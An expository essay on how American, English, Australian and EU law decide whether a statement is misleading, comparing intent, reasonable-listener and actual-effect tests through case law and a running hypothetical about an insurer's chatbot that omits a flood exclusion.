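# Speaker intent, reasonable listener and actual effect as legal tests of misleadingness

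## What makes a statement misleading in law

Many areas of law, including fraud, perjury, advertising, securities and consumer protection, forbid people and companies to mislead others. These areas developed separately and lawyers mostly study them separately, but the same problems recur in all of them. Klass (2018), in *The Law of Deception*, proposes treating them as one field and defines deception as an act or omission that wrongfully causes a false belief in another person. Causing a false belief is not always wrongful. If a colleague sees Klass carrying an umbrella back to the office and wrongly concludes that rain is on the way, he has not deceived her unless he meant to fool her or owed her a duty to prevent the mistake.

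Courts and regulators use three main tests to decide whether a statement is misleading. Under an intent test, liability depends on what the speaker knew, believed or intended. Under a reasonable-listener test, it depends on how a reasonable or average member of the audience would understand the statement. An actual-effect test requires proof that real people formed a false belief. The same statement can be lawful under one test and unlawful under another. American law uses all three, sometimes within one statute.

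### One answer, three tests

An invented case shows how the three tests differ. A homeowner asks the chatbot on her insurer's website, "Am I covered for water damage?" The chatbot answers, "Your policy covers burst pipes and leaking appliances." This is true, but it omits the policy's exclusion for flooding. The homeowner had been considering separate flood cover and now decides not to buy it. Some months later a river floods her ground floor, and the insurer, correctly applying the policy, refuses to pay.

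A court applying an intent test would ask whether someone at the insurer knew that customers would take the answer to include floods, and wanted them to. It would look for evidence in drafts, instructions and internal emails. If a copywriter wrote the sentence in good faith and forgot about flooding, a strict intent test would clear the insurer. When software writes the answer, it is harder to say whose state of mind counts.

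Under a reasonable-listener test, the court considers the words and their context rather than what the speaker intended or what any actual listener believed, so a judge could decide the question without testimony from customers. The homeowner asked about water damage in general and got a list of two things. An ordinary policyholder could well take that list as complete, or at least assume that it left out nothing as large as a flood. The insurer would reply that the two items are plainly examples, and that homeowners know that floods are a special case.

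Under an actual-effect test, the main evidence comes from those customers, because the test depends on whether the answer led them to believe that their policies covered floods. The homeowner can testify that it led her to believe this. Complaints from others would also help, as would a survey that accounted for people who held the belief before they asked.

Small changes in the facts can make the tests give different results. Suppose a manager worded the answer to keep customers from asking about floods, but everyone who read it already knew of the exclusion. The manager intended to mislead, yet nobody formed a false belief. The forgetful copywriter had no such intent, but perhaps hundreds of customers think they have flood cover.

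### The elements of a claim

A representation is an assertion, by words or conduct, that something is so. Klass explains that to prove a misrepresentation, a plaintiff typically has to establish that the defendant spoke certain words in certain circumstances, that the words had a certain meaning in those circumstances, and that what they meant was untrue. Nobody would dispute what the chatbot wrote or what the policy excludes, so the disagreement would be about what the chatbot's words meant, which is a matter of interpretation.

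An implied claim is something a statement conveys without saying it. In the classic illustration, from a New York case of 1931, a seller of land tells the buyer about two planned roads nearby but not about a third that will run through the property. Lawyers call this a half-truth. *Meaning, Purpose, and Cause in the Law of Deception* (Klass, 2012) describes a case closer to the insurer's answer. V.S.H. Realty bought an oil storage facility from Texaco and later discovered several leaks. V.S.H. said it had asked about leaks repeatedly and Texaco had disclosed one. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded that disclosing one leak could carry "some implication of exclusivity", meaning that Texaco knew of no others. Klass traces the implication to a rule of ordinary conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described, which is that people expect each other to be as informative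 as the exchange requires. Someone who asks an important question and gets a partial list therefore assumes the list is complete.

A lawyer could also describe the chatbot's silence about floods as a misleading omission. In its policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), the American agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, treats an omission as misleading when a seller leaves out qualifying information that consumers need to avoid being misled. The FTC adds that some omissions are not deceptive even though the missing information would have helped consumers. If the homeowner had asked only about burst pipes, a plain "yes" would also have left out floods, but it is hard to see how that would have misled her.

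A claim is material if it is likely to affect the listener's decision. The FTC presumes materiality for express claims and for information about a product's central characteristics, which clearly include what a policy covers. The agency calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept", reasoning that consumers who would have chosen differently without the claim have already been injured.

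Reliance, which is narrower, means acting on a statement because one believed it. A private plaintiff suing for deceit, the civil wrong of lying, must prove both reliance and a financial loss. The homeowner relied on the answer when she dropped her plan to buy flood cover. A neighbour who read the same answer but already had flood cover did not rely on it, so he has no claim in deceit. The FTC could still act over the answer he received, because its test is whether a practice is likely to mislead.

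The remaining element is fault, the state of mind or lack of care that makes a speaker legally responsible. Fault ranges from deliberate lying to carelessness, and some laws do not require it. Fraud requires scienter, a guilty state of mind, which usually means knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is true.

### Deception, blame and evidence

Arguments about misleading statements often confuse three questions: what makes an act deceptive, what makes the speaker blameworthy, and what counts as evidence of either. Intent usually causes the confusion because it can bear on any of the three.

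Sometimes an act is deceptive only because of the intent behind it. In *Schneider v. Heath*, an English case of 1813, a shipowner kept his vessel afloat so that a buyer would not discover its rotten hull. He made no false statement by doing so, and keeping a ship in the water is not unusual. Klass points out that the owner would not have been liable for concealment if he had left it there because the dry dock was full.

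In plain misrepresentation, the false statement is enough to identify the wrong, and the speaker's state of mind determines how severely the law responds. A party to a contract who makes a material false statement can be liable for punitive damages if they lied, but only for compensation if they were careless. If the mistake was innocent, the other party can only rescind the contract.

Intent can also help prove other elements of a claim. Jartran, a rival of the truck-rental company U-Haul, ran advertisements comparing its own temporary promotional prices with U-Haul's standard prices plus temporary fees. Federal false advertising law does not require proof of intent, but the Ninth Circuit held that when a company spends substantial sums trying to deceive consumers, courts can presume that it succeeded unless it proves otherwise. The FTC similarly presumes that an interpretation is reasonable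 if the seller meant to convey it, and infers that an implied claim was material if the seller intended to make it.

Suppose the homeowner's lawyer finds an email in which a manager at the insurer writes, "Leave floods out, it only puts people off renewing." The email could make what would otherwise be mere silence count as concealment, justify heavier damages, and help show that customers understood the answer as the manager hoped. A judge who confuses these uses may excuse a misleading answer because nobody meant any harm, or treat a bad motive as conclusive proof that someone was misled.

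The FTC will consider a survey of what consumers took an advertisement to mean, because it helps establish what a reasonable reading is. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was deceived, whereas a plaintiff under an actual-effect test cannot win without proving it.

### Klass's three kinds of law

Klass's 2012 article gives the best-developed classification in the field, sorting laws by how they identify the conduct they forbid.

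Purpose-based laws prohibit acts done with a wrongful aim, such as concealing the rotten hull or bait-and-switch advertising. A shop that advertises a bargain it does not want to sell breaks the bait-and-switch rule even if it keeps one or two in stock, but a shop that honestly runs out does not. Interpretive laws, of which Klass's main example is deceit, prohibit untrue statements. A judge or jury must therefore first work out what the speaker's words meant and then check that meaning against the facts.

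Causal-predictive laws regulate a practice by its likely effect on people's beliefs, regardless of its meaning or purpose. New York bars a company from putting its own printed consumer contract into evidence if the type is smaller than 8 points, because people do not read tiny print. Other such rules rest on experiments. FTC researchers gave about 800 recent mortgage customers one of two disclosure forms and then questioned them about the terms. Customers understood them significantly better with a redesigned form than with the existing ones. Neither form was false, and the researchers did not need to ask why lenders used the old one. Klass says this method works only for features that recur in much the same form across many transactions.

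All three methods could apply to the insurer. An interpretive law would apply if the answer implied that the policy covered floods, and a purpose-based law would apply if someone worded the answer to hide the exclusion. A causal-predictive law would probably be a rule made in advance. For example, it might require every answer about cover to list the main exclusions, because trials had shown that customers otherwise overestimate their cover.

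These categories match the three tests only roughly: purpose with intent, interpretation with the reasonable listener, and prediction with actual effect. Klass classifies laws by what they forbid, whereas the tests concern everything on which liability depends. For example, he classifies deceit as interpretive because the law identifies the wrong by the falsity of the statement, but the plaintiff must also prove scienter, so in practice deceit also imposes an intent test.

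Courts do not always judge a statement by how a reasonable listener would interpret it. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a witness in a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The witness replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account. A jury found that he intended to deceive, and the Supreme Court accepted that in casual conversation a listener might reasonably infer that he had never had a personal account. It still overturned his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true. In 1998 the Sixth Circuit distinguished the case and refused this defence to a witness whose answers were responsive but deliberately misleading.

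The Supreme Court ruled similarly on another criminal statute in 2025, holding unanimously that a ban on knowingly making a "false statement" does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 in three loans from a bank that later failed. He told the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had taken over collection, that he had borrowed $110,000. According to The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States (U.S. Supreme Court, March 2025)* (2025), that was the amount of one of the loans. The justices left the lower courts to consider whether Thompson's statement was in fact false, according to ABA Journal's *Merely misleading statements aren't illegal under false statements law, Supreme Court says*.

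The two schemes differ most in consumer protection. Klass places much of the FTC's work under predicted effect, and the mortgage study fits that description well. But predicting that a practice will probably mislead does not require proof that it did, so even a purely causal-predictive law need not impose an actual-effect test. In ordinary advertising cases, the FTC also often applies a reasonable-listener test by interpreting the advertisement itself, asking for outside evidence only where the text does not settle what it implies. When Kraft objected to this practice in a case about its processed cheese, the Seventh Circuit upheld it, reasoning that the Commission, unlike a court, has the expertise to detect deception without such evidence. Klass suspects that the court reversed their strengths, since agencies are good at weighing studies and judges and juries are good at deciding what people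 mean. He may well be right about who should do each task, but the case is evidence against classifying all of the FTC's work as prediction.

### Which regimes use which test

The Lanham Act, under which companies sue competitors over false advertising, combines these tests. If an advertisement is literally false, the court presumes that it deceives. If it is literally true but allegedly implies something false, the plaintiff generally needs surveys or similar evidence of how consumers understood it, unless the words necessarily imply the falsehood. Proof of deliberate deception can also replace the survey evidence, as in U-Haul.

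Securities law also combines tests. Fraud requires scienter, but courts interpret a company's statement as a reasonable investor would. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share-offering documents, the Supreme Court held that a reasonable investor expects a stated opinion to fit the information the company has. The table therefore gives only the main test for each regime.

| Regime | Main test | Consequence for an answer like the insurer's |
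|---|---|---|
| Perjury | Intent test, but only for literally false statements | No offence if a witness gave it under oath, since it is true |
| Deceit | Intent test, with meaning taken from a reasonable listener | Liability if the speaker knew that it misled and the homeowner relied on it |
| Securities fraud | Intent test, usually knowledge or recklessness | Liability possible if a company knowingly gave investors a partial answer of this kind |
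| Consumer protection (FTC) | Reasonable-listener test | Liability if reasonable customers would probably think floods were covered |
| False advertising (Lanham Act) | Actual-effect test for most implied claims | A competitor would usually need survey evidence if the sentence ran as an advertisement |

Perjury and consumer protection law differ the most, and Klass offers reasons why legislators and judges might want them to. A witness under hostile questioning is not in a cooperative conversation, and a lawyer who gets an evasive answer can press for a better one. The Court in *Bronston* also worried that harsh perjury rules would discourage people from testifying. People who see an advertisement cannot ask it follow-up questions. In everyday commerce, people need to be able to rely on the ordinary meaning of what they are told, because they are unlikely to have any legal rule of interpretation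 in mind. The homeowner could have typed a second question, as a cross-examining lawyer would have, but she had no reason to suspect that the first answer was incomplete.

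## Tests that look at the speaker's mind

Under an intent test, a plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove what the speaker was thinking when they made the statement. Lawyers rank states of mind by blameworthiness, from purpose at the top down to innocence, and each law requires a minimum level. In the table, a copywriter at the homeowner's insurer has written, "Your policy covers burst pipes and leaking appliances," and customers take this to include floods.

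| State of mind | The copywriter | Laws with this minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants customers to believe that they have flood cover | Fraudulent concealment; bait-and-switch advertising |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain that they will believe it, whether or not he wants them to | Perjury; false statements to the FDIC about a loan |
| Recklessness | Sees a substantial risk that they will believe it and goes ahead | Deceit; securities fraud, according to federal appeals courts |
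| Negligence | Does not see the risk, but a careful writer would have | Negligent misrepresentation |
| Innocence | Does not see the risk, and a careful writer would have missed it too | Cancelling a contract over a material false statement; literally false advertising under the Lanham Act |

The middle three definitions follow the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. Gergen uses the Code in *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* (2018) to explain what fraud requires. The biggest gap is between recklessness and negligence, because a reckless speaker has noticed the risk of misleading people and a negligent one has not. Gergen points out that even gross negligence is not a mental state; an extremely careless speaker can still believe everything they say.

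A speaker can be wrong about the facts or about how people will understand the words. The copywriter may know that the policy excludes floods but not realise that his two examples look like a complete list. Section 527 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, covers ambiguous statements like this. Someone who knows that a statement has one true meaning and one false meaning commits fraud if he intends the listener to take the false one, or does not care which the listener takes. A copywriter who never noticed the false meaning has therefore not committed fraud.

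### Perjury, deceit and securities fraud

Two federal statutes cover most perjury. Section 1621 of the criminal code applies to anyone under oath who "willfully" states something material that "he does not believe to be true". Congress added section 1623 in 1970 for testimony in federal courts and before grand juries, and it punishes anyone who "knowingly" makes a false material declaration. Perjury is easier to prove under section 1623 because it drops the traditional requirement under section 1621 of two witnesses to the falsehood, or one witness and some corroboration. Under section 1623, prosecutors also need not prove which of two contradictory sworn statements was false, although the witness has a defence if he believed each one when he made it.

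The wording of section 1621 is close to the moral definition of a lie. Alexander and Sherwin (2003), in *Deception in Morality and Law*, define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false but wants the audience to think he believes. By that definition, a person who tries to deceive but happens to be right has still lied. Courts do not convict such a person of perjury, because they also require the testimony to be false.

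The Sixth Circuit made its exception for deliberately misleading answers in *United States v. DeZarn*. Investigators asked a Kentucky National Guard official about a party in 1991, but the party they meant was in 1990, and he answered as if they meant a different gathering. The court held that looking only at the precision of the question would overlook what matters most in perjury, which is the intent to testify falsely and so mislead the questioner.

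The leading case on deceit is *Derry v Peek*, which the House of Lords decided in 1889. The directors of a tramway company in Plymouth published a prospectus saying that the company had the right to use steam power. The company needed the Board of Trade's consent, which the directors took for granted but the Board largely refused. The company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares in reliance on the prospectus, sued. He lost because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote. Lord Herschell explained that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, without caring whether it is true or false. An honest belief therefore defeats the claim even if it is unreasonable, but the more unreasonable the belief, the harder it is to convince a judge that the speaker held it.

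Section 526 of the Restatement covers some speakers who believe what they say. It applies to a speaker who knows or believes that his statement is false, who lacks the confidence he claims, or who knows that he lacks the basis he claims. A surveyor who says, "I've inspected the roof and it's sound," without having inspected it commits fraud if the roof turns out to be rotten, even if he sincerely thought it was sound. Courts often say that a plaintiff must also prove an intent to deceive, but according to Klass, they rarely require separate proof of it once the plaintiff has shown knowledge or reckless indifference.

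The Supreme Court adopted a similar position for securities fraud in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). The president of a Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into special accounts that did not exist. The customers sued the firm's auditors, arguing that a careful audit would have uncovered the president's rule that nobody else could open his mail. The Court held that investors suing for damages must prove scienter, which it defined as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". It ruled that carelessness was not enough but left open whether recklessness was. Appeals courts have since accepted recklessness, usually in a strict form that comes close to knowledge.

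Investors also have to make a persuasive case about the defendant's state of mind before they can see the company's internal documents. Since 1995, a complaint of securities fraud has had to allege facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that judges must weigh this inference against innocent explanations and let the case continue only if fraud is at least as plausible as any of them. Investors often have to meet this standard using public filings and the recollections of former employees.

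### Proving intent without a confession

People who intend to deceive seldom say so in writing, so lawyers usually infer intent from circumstances. They generally begin with whether the speaker had access to facts that contradicted the statement. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) describes strong evidence of this kind. Patrick Thompson took out loans of $110,000 in 2011, $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014. In 2018 he received an invoice for $269,120.58, including interest. In a recorded call to the company collecting the debt, he said that he had "no idea where the 269 number comes from". A prosecutor could argue that few people forget borrowing a further $109,000. The defence could point out that he said on the recording, "I think it was $110,000".

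Motive helps to rule out an innocent mistake. If Thompson had overstated his debt, nobody would have suspected fraud. But motive is weak evidence by itself, because almost every borrower would like to owe less and almost every executive would like a higher share price. The Court said in *Tellabs* that personal financial gain can weigh heavily in favour of scienter, but that a complaint can succeed without it.

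Concealment is often the most persuasive evidence of a speaker's state of mind. *Novel Criminal Fraud* (Buell, 2006) uses the term "badges of guilt" for signs that a person hid part of the truth about their conduct to avoid other people's disapproval. Such signs are evidence of what courts call consciousness of wrongdoing, which means knowing that others would consider the conduct wrong. This is easier to prove than knowledge that a particular law forbids the conduct.

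The idea comes from a 1601 case. Pearce, who owed money to several people, signed over all his possessions to one creditor, Twyne, but went on using them. Lord Coke advised anyone accepting property from a debtor to do it publicly, in front of the neighbours, because "secrecy is a mark of fraud".

Buell finds that modern judges reason the same way, especially about conduct that nobody has previously treated as fraud. In *United States v. Dial* (1985), a commodities broker had traded for himself ahead of a client's order. He used an account with a deliberately obscure name, and his accomplice ordered its records deleted. The Seventh Circuit said that this concealment made it unnecessary to decide whether the same trades would have been criminal if made openly. In a 1991 stock manipulation case, the Second Circuit reversed the conviction of a trader who had bought his shares conspicuously in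 the open market. It found none of the usual signs of manipulation, such as fictitious accounts or matched orders.

These inferences can go wrong. People also keep secrets out of embarrassment or to protect their privacy, and some swindlers hide nothing. When two former Tyco executives stood trial for looting the company, some jurors saw intent in their efforts to hide what they did, while others thought their showy spending suggested innocence. A second jury convicted them. Buell accepts that the method is imperfect and misses some guilty people.

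He also separates concealment from silence, which is weak evidence of fault because markets do not expect complete openness. An insurer that leaves floods out of an answer has only been silent. If a manager then deletes customers' complaints about that answer before an inspection, the deletion is a badge of guilt. But it proves only that the manager feared what an inspector would think, and a court would still have to decide what the manager expected customers to believe.

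### What a company knows

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute its employees' thoughts to it. This is simple when the person who makes a statement knows it is false, since companies are generally liable for frauds that employees commit in the course of their work. It is harder when one employee makes the statement and another has the knowledge. For example, the insurer's copywriter may honestly think his answer is clear while someone in the claims department hears every week from customers who misunderstood it.

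In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit allowed a jury to combine what several employees knew. The bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who split each one among several cheques. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that companies routinely divide up information and should not escape liability just because no single employee knew everything.

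In *Armstrong v Strain*, in the early 1950s, English judges refused to combine two people's states of mind to establish deceit. The owner of a bungalow knew about its defects, but the agent who praised it to buyers did not. Mr Justice Devlin held that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit took a similar view of the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government. In securities cases, the Fifth Circuit looks for scienter in the officials who made or approved the statement or supplied information for it.

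The Seventh Circuit took a position between these when *Tellabs* returned to it in 2008. Judge Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Investors would not need to name the guilty executive, because people senior enough to know the truth must have approved such an announcement. This approach requires less proof but still assumes that somebody at the company knew the statement was false.

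The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of wrong. The bank had a legal duty to report, and a company with such a duty can reasonably be expected to combine its information. Liability for deceit requires dishonesty, and it is hard to see who was dishonest if the copywriter was sincere and the claims handler never saw his answer. Combining what the employees knew cannot create a purpose that none of them had. The strongest argument for combining their knowledge is that companies could otherwise profit from keeping their writers ignorant. Recklessness already covers part of that problem, since a manager who keeps complaints away from the people writing the answers has probably noticed the risk that the answers will mislead.

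### When intent is not enough

A speaker can intend to mislead and still commit no offence. Alexander and Sherwin retell the story of Saint Athanasius, who was rowing down a river when he met men hunting for him. They did not recognise him and asked where they could find the saint. He meant to deceive them but answered truthfully, "He is not far from here," and they hurried on.

Section 1014, the statute in *Thompson*, has two mental elements: the speaker must know that the statement is false and must make it for the purpose of influencing the FDIC. The lower courts thought that these elements and a misleading statement were enough for a conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the statute covers only a "false statement". Chief Justice Roberts used an example from argument in which a doctor tells a patient, "I've done a hundred of these surgeries," when 99 of the patients died.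 The government agreed that this could be both true and misleading. Many other federal statutes prohibit "false or misleading" statements, and the Court inferred that Congress would have used both words here if it had meant both.

The decision protects misleading speakers less than it may appear to, because the same words can be true in one conversation and false in another. Thompson conceded that his statement would have been false if he had made it in reply to "did you borrow $269,000?" He was also alleged to have said that he borrowed the $110,000 for "home improvement", when the money had gone into a law firm, and he did not argue that this statement was true.

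The ruling may not have helped him much either. Howe reports in *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on "false statement" charges* that he had already served four months in prison. The Hill reports in *Supreme Court sides with ex-Chicago alderperson in corruption conviction appeal* that Justices Alito and Jackson pointed out that the trial judge had told the jury to consider only whether the statements were false. Jackson therefore saw little for the appeals court to do except uphold the verdict.

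Fraudulent concealment does not require a false statement. The Restatement defines it as intentionally preventing another person from acquiring material information, so the purpose makes the act wrongful. In a 1946 Michigan case, a seller of aluminium allegedly put undamaged sheets on top of each bundle to hide the corroded ones beneath. Klass concludes that nobody can conceal something negligently, or even recklessly, in this sense.

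Klass would apply the same rule to what he calls misdirection, in which a person hides nothing and instead exploits the conclusions that others will draw. Wells Fargo allegedly set aside too little money against bad loans, which could lead investors to underestimate how risky its lending was. The Ninth Circuit suggested that reckless disregard of how investors would interpret the figure could be enough for liability. Klass considers this too broad for the law of deceit, with good reason. Banks have to choose some figure for their reserves, and investors will draw conclusions from any figure. If the bank has not made a false statement, its purpose is the main difference between a trick and a poor estimate.

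### Gergen's case for intended reliance

American deceit law once paid much more attention to purpose. Gergen explains that a plaintiff had to prove both that the defendant knew a statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the defendant intended the plaintiff to rely on it in the way the plaintiff did. The second requirement led to some unpopular results. In a 1928 Michigan case, company officers published false financial information to sell bonds. People who relied on the same information to buy the company's shares recovered nothing, because the officers had meant to deceive only the bond buyers.

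In the mid-twentieth century, American courts dropped the requirement that the speaker intend the victim to rely on the statement, so that fraudsters would also be liable to victims whose reliance they had reason to expect. Gergen argues that this accidentally helped fraudsters. Courts had long refused claims over statements such as sales talk on the ground that the buyer's reliance was not "justifiable". This made sense while the law required intended reliance, since a dealer who calls a car the best in town does not usually expect anyone to take it literally. Without that requirement, judges needed another reason to refuse such claims and began to ask whether a reasonable person would have believed the statement.

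In England, a victim's foolishness is no defence to deceit, but a defendant in the United States can now win by arguing that only a fool would have believed him. Gergen describes a court that thought a woman unreasonable for relying on her fiancé's valuation of her engagement ring. Graduates of several lower-tier law schools sued over misleading employment statistics, and judges dismissed most of the claims at the outset because they thought it unreasonable to choose a school based on those figures. The graduates never got to look for evidence of what the schools intended.

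Gergen would restore the old rule and treat unreasonable reliance only as a sign that the defendant probably did not intend it. A plaintiff could overcome that presumption with clear and convincing evidence that the defendant deliberately exploited his gullibility. Gergen admits that most such claims would still fail, probably including those against the law schools, and that the old rule would again leave some unintended victims without a remedy. He considers this the smaller injustice because the old rule limits how many people can sue a fraudster, while the present rule lets some fraudsters escape altogether.

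Gergen's argument is most convincing when the fraudster has chosen a victim. He describes the old form of deceit as "intensely personal", with one individual trying to get into the mind of another. But a law school that publishes a table of statistics for thousands of applicants may have no particular reader in mind, and it would be difficult to prove what the school wanted the least careful applicants to believe.

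Gergen's history also complicates Klass's classification of deceit as an interpretive law. Gergen agrees that the label fits modern American deceit, but says that for much of deceit's history the wrong depended on the defendant's purpose. He thinks deceit has so few rules for interpreting what people say because judges did not need them while they were asking what the defendant was trying to achieve.

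### The case for and against

Buell argues for looking at the speaker's mind mainly because nobody can list every fraud in advance, and a detailed list would show dishonest people what to avoid. He imagines a chief executive whose banks are demanding money as her company's share price falls. She draws $5 million from a company credit line twenty times in six months. The board has previously allowed her to repay such a loan with company stock, and lawyers have advised that such repayments are not sales she must report publicly. Legislators could hardly have written a rule for this arrangement beforehand. A court using Buell's method would look for signs that she was hiding it from people who would have objected.

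A broad prohibition can be unfair to people who could not have known that it applied to them. Buell replies that someone who tries to hide their conduct already knows that others would condemn it, and is as blameworthy as someone who commits a familiar fraud. The Tenth Circuit reasoned similarly about the promoters of the Salt Lake City Olympics, who had made payments to members of the International Olympic Committee. It reinstated the charges against them partly because their efforts to hide the payments made it unlikely that they had no warning. They were acquitted at trial, and Buell suggests that this may have been because the payments had not really been secret.

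One objection to intent tests is the cost of finding out what people were thinking. Alexander and Sherwin suggest this cost may be why the law condemns deception in general terms but tolerates much of it in its detailed rules. Disapproval and loss of reputation may also control deception better than courts do. Intent tests can also reward ignorance, because a company that never asks how customers understand its answers will have less knowledge for a plaintiff to prove.

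The more serious objection is that honest mistakes can do as much damage as lies. A homeowner without flood cover loses the same amount whether the copywriter was dishonest or forgetful. Parliament accepted this point soon after *Derry v Peek*, when it passed the Directors Liability Act of 1890. The Act made directors pay compensation for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them, so honest belief alone was no longer a defence.

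## Tests that ask how a reasonable listener would understand

Under a reasonable-listener test, a court reaches the same verdict whether the copywriter was dishonest or forgetful. It can do so without finding any customer whom the answer misled.

In *Chern v. Bank of America* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that "Intent of the disseminator and knowledge of the customer are both irrelevant." The bank quoted interest "per annum" but calculated it on a year of 360 days, so a loan quoted at 9 per cent would cost 9.125 per cent over a full year. The Washington Legal Foundation (2016), a pro-business legal group, describes the customer who sued as "uniquely incapable of being deceived" by this, but the court revived her claim.

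Under a reasonable-consumer test, a customer who suffers real harm can still lose. Zion Lavie, who had an old ulcer, had been avoiding aspirin on his doctor's advice. In 1994 he saw advertisements for Aleve, a new painkiller that its makers called gentler to the stomach lining than aspirin. He took it for a cold and was hospitalized with serious bleeding. He argued that the television commercials implied that Aleve would not upset the stomach at all. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble Co*, Presiding Justice Kline (2003) upheld the judgment against him because the trial judge had found the comparison true and the commercials unlikely to deceive reasonable consumers.

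These laws don't require proof of intent or of actual victims, mainly because they exist to stop misleading statements as well as to compensate people for them. If a regulator had to show that someone had been misled, it would have to let an advertisement run until that happened. If it had to prove intent, it couldn't stop a company that was misleading people without meaning to. The Melbourne barrister Pearce (2023) writes in *The target audience test for misleading or deceptive conduct in Australian law* that Australian judges will hear evidence from a customer who formed a false belief and may find it persuasive, but must still decide for themselves whether the conduct was misleading.

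### From the audience to the likely belief

A court begins by identifying the audience, and this can decide the case. In 1999 a Californian car dealership unsuccessfully challenged the same method of calculating interest that had caused the bank legal trouble in *Chern*. The lender was dealing with car dealerships rather than the public, so the court considered how a reasonable dealership would understand the rate. This dealership had known about the method and agreed to it. The FTC likewise judges advertising for a cure aimed at terminally ill people by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises. It judges prescription drug advertisements aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

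Companies do not always reveal who their target audience is. If a plaintiff claims that an advertisement apparently meant for everyone really targets a vulnerable group, Kline requires the trial court to decide whether that is true. The audience for the insurer's chatbot is easier to identify, since it consists of policyholders with a home to protect. If only insurance brokers used the chatbot, its answer about burst pipes and leaking appliances would probably not mislead anyone.

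Next the court decides what the model member of that audience knows and how much care they take. In *Self Care v Allergan* (2023), the makers of Botox sued over a face cream that a rival advertised as an "instant Botox alternative". They argued that the phrase promised results as long-lasting as an injection's. The High Court of Australia disagreed because it assumed the ordinary buyer would know that Botox is an injection that only health professionals give, whereas the cream was a cheaper product that people bought at a pharmacy and applied themselves. The Court found it hard to see why anyone who knew this would expect the cream to last as long through washing and exercise.

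Ten years earlier, the same court had given consumers' knowledge less weight. TPG, an internet provider, advertised a low monthly price and mentioned less prominently that customers had to buy other services to get it. Many consumers knew that companies sold internet access in bundles, but the majority held that the advertisements were still misleading. The insurer would want its case to resemble the one about the cream, since its best argument is that homeowners already know floods are a special case.

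The court then reads the whole message as that person would. The FTC describes this as looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". The label of Listerine mouthwash put the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a list of uses that included colds and sore throats. The Commission found that the combination conveyed that Listerine could prevent or cure colds by killing germs.

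A correction helps only if the audience is likely to notice it and take it seriously. In a 1970s case about a car dealer, buyers had signed contracts indicating that they could get a loan without credit life insurance. The FTC still found deception because salespeople had persuaded some of them to ignore this warning. In another case, the FTC decided that the text of a contest advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline, since nobody could enter the contest without reading the text. By this reasoning, the flood exclusion in the homeowner's policy would not help the insurer much, because she probably asked the chatbot so that she would not have to read the policy. A standard line telling her to consult her documents might not help either, but placing "Floods are not covered" next to the list almost certainly would.

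The last step is to decide whether a material false belief is likely. A homeowner who reads the answer, wonders about floods and looks up the exclusion has been confused but not misled. Pearce notes that merely causing confusion does not break the Australian law. Legal systems differ on how likely the mistake must be and how many people must be at risk of making it.

### The FTC and California

The FTC's 1983 policy statement began as a letter to the chairman of a congressional committee, and two commissioners dissented. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Commission then adopted it in a 1984 decision, *Cliffdale Associates*. The statement excludes outlandish readings. For example, an American baker does not deceive anyone by using the name "Danish pastry", even though some people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

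A reading can be reasonable even if most people do not share it. The FTC considers a material practice deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", but does not specify a percentage. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for it.

The FTC is cautious about cases involving cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because sellers of these products depend on repeat customers. Home insurance, by contrast, is expensive, and most customers find out how good it is only after something has gone wrong.

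In *Lavie*, California's Attorney General argued for a more protective test, under which courts would judge advertisements by their effect on the "least sophisticated consumer". Federal courts use a similar standard for debt-collection letters. Kline replied that California had never used this standard in advertising cases unless the advertiser targeted vulnerable people. He interpreted "likely to deceive" to mean that "a significant portion" of consumers, acting reasonably, could probably be misled.

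Kline's reasonable consumer may be "unwary or trusting" and has no duty to investigate whether an advertisement is true. Because Kline relied partly on the FTC's approach, California's "significant portion" may mean much the same as the FTC's "significant minority". But the FTC says explicitly that a majority need not be misled, and the Californian phrase gives a defendant more room to argue about how many consumers must be.

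### The average consumer in European law

The Court of Justice of the European Union describes the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This standard description comes from *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a case about egg boxes that advertised hens fed on six kinds of grain. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 adopted it, taking into account social, cultural and linguistic factors. The Directive adds that the test is not statistical, so national judges must use their own judgment to decide how such a person would typically react.

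Critics have long complained that the average consumer is too rational to resemble real people. In *Compass Banca*, an Italian court put this complaint to the Court of Justice. As Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, the bank gave people signing for a loan a second contract, for insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority found that customers widely saw the two as one inseparable offer. It blamed framing, the effect of how a choice is presented on what people choose, and fined the bank €4.7 million. The Italian court asked whether the average consumer should reflect what psychologists have learned about such effects.

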